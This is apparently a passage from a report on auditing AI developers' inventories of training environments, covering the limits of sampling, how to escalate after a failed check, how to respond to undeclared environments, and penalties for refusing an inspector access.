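The checks would also miss some past training. If a developer deleted an environment and its rollouts before it had any duty to keep them, the inspector might find only a gap in the records, which careless record-keeping can also cause. Comparing the model's skills with its declared training is unlikely to show whether undeclared training took place, because models can improve at agent work after training on other things.

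None of these methods can show that an inventory is complete. An inspection report should therefore state what the inspector sampled, which computers the sample covered, and how large an omission it could have missed, so that others can weigh the finding. For example, an inspector could write, "We found no undeclared environments in 600 requests from this cluster."

### After a failed check

Inspectors should first ask the developer about a failed check, because many failures will have mundane explanations. For example, a digest may differ because the developer converted a file, or a replay because a package has changed. Baker and colleagues propose increasingly burdensome responses to ambiguous evidence: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive access, a temporary pause, and partial penalties.

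If the explanation for a false entry is unsatisfactory, the inspector would next enlarge the sample. If 3 of Example Lab's 300 sampled entries were false, the best estimate for the whole list would be 20 false entries, but the true number could plausibly be from about 4 to nearly 60. The inspector should test more entries by the same team or from the same generator, since mistakes often have a common cause. A wrong licence might need only a correction, but a wrong tier, network setting or record of use would justify checking every entry that the same person signed.

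An inspector who finds an undeclared environment should ask who made it, which accounts launched it and which models trained in it, then look for other environments with the same owner or starting files. Meanwhile, the developer should stop using it. If it can affect real systems, the pause should start before the investigation does and extend to similar environments until the developer has checked their sandboxes. Stopping a whole cluster would be reasonable only if there were signs of continuing, serious violations, because it would also stop a great deal of permitted work.

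Refusing access needs its own penalty. Otherwise, a developer hiding a serious violation would do better to block the inspection than to allow it. Baker and colleagues note that a rule can make refusal to cooperate itself a violation, so the regulator would not have to prove what the missing records contained.
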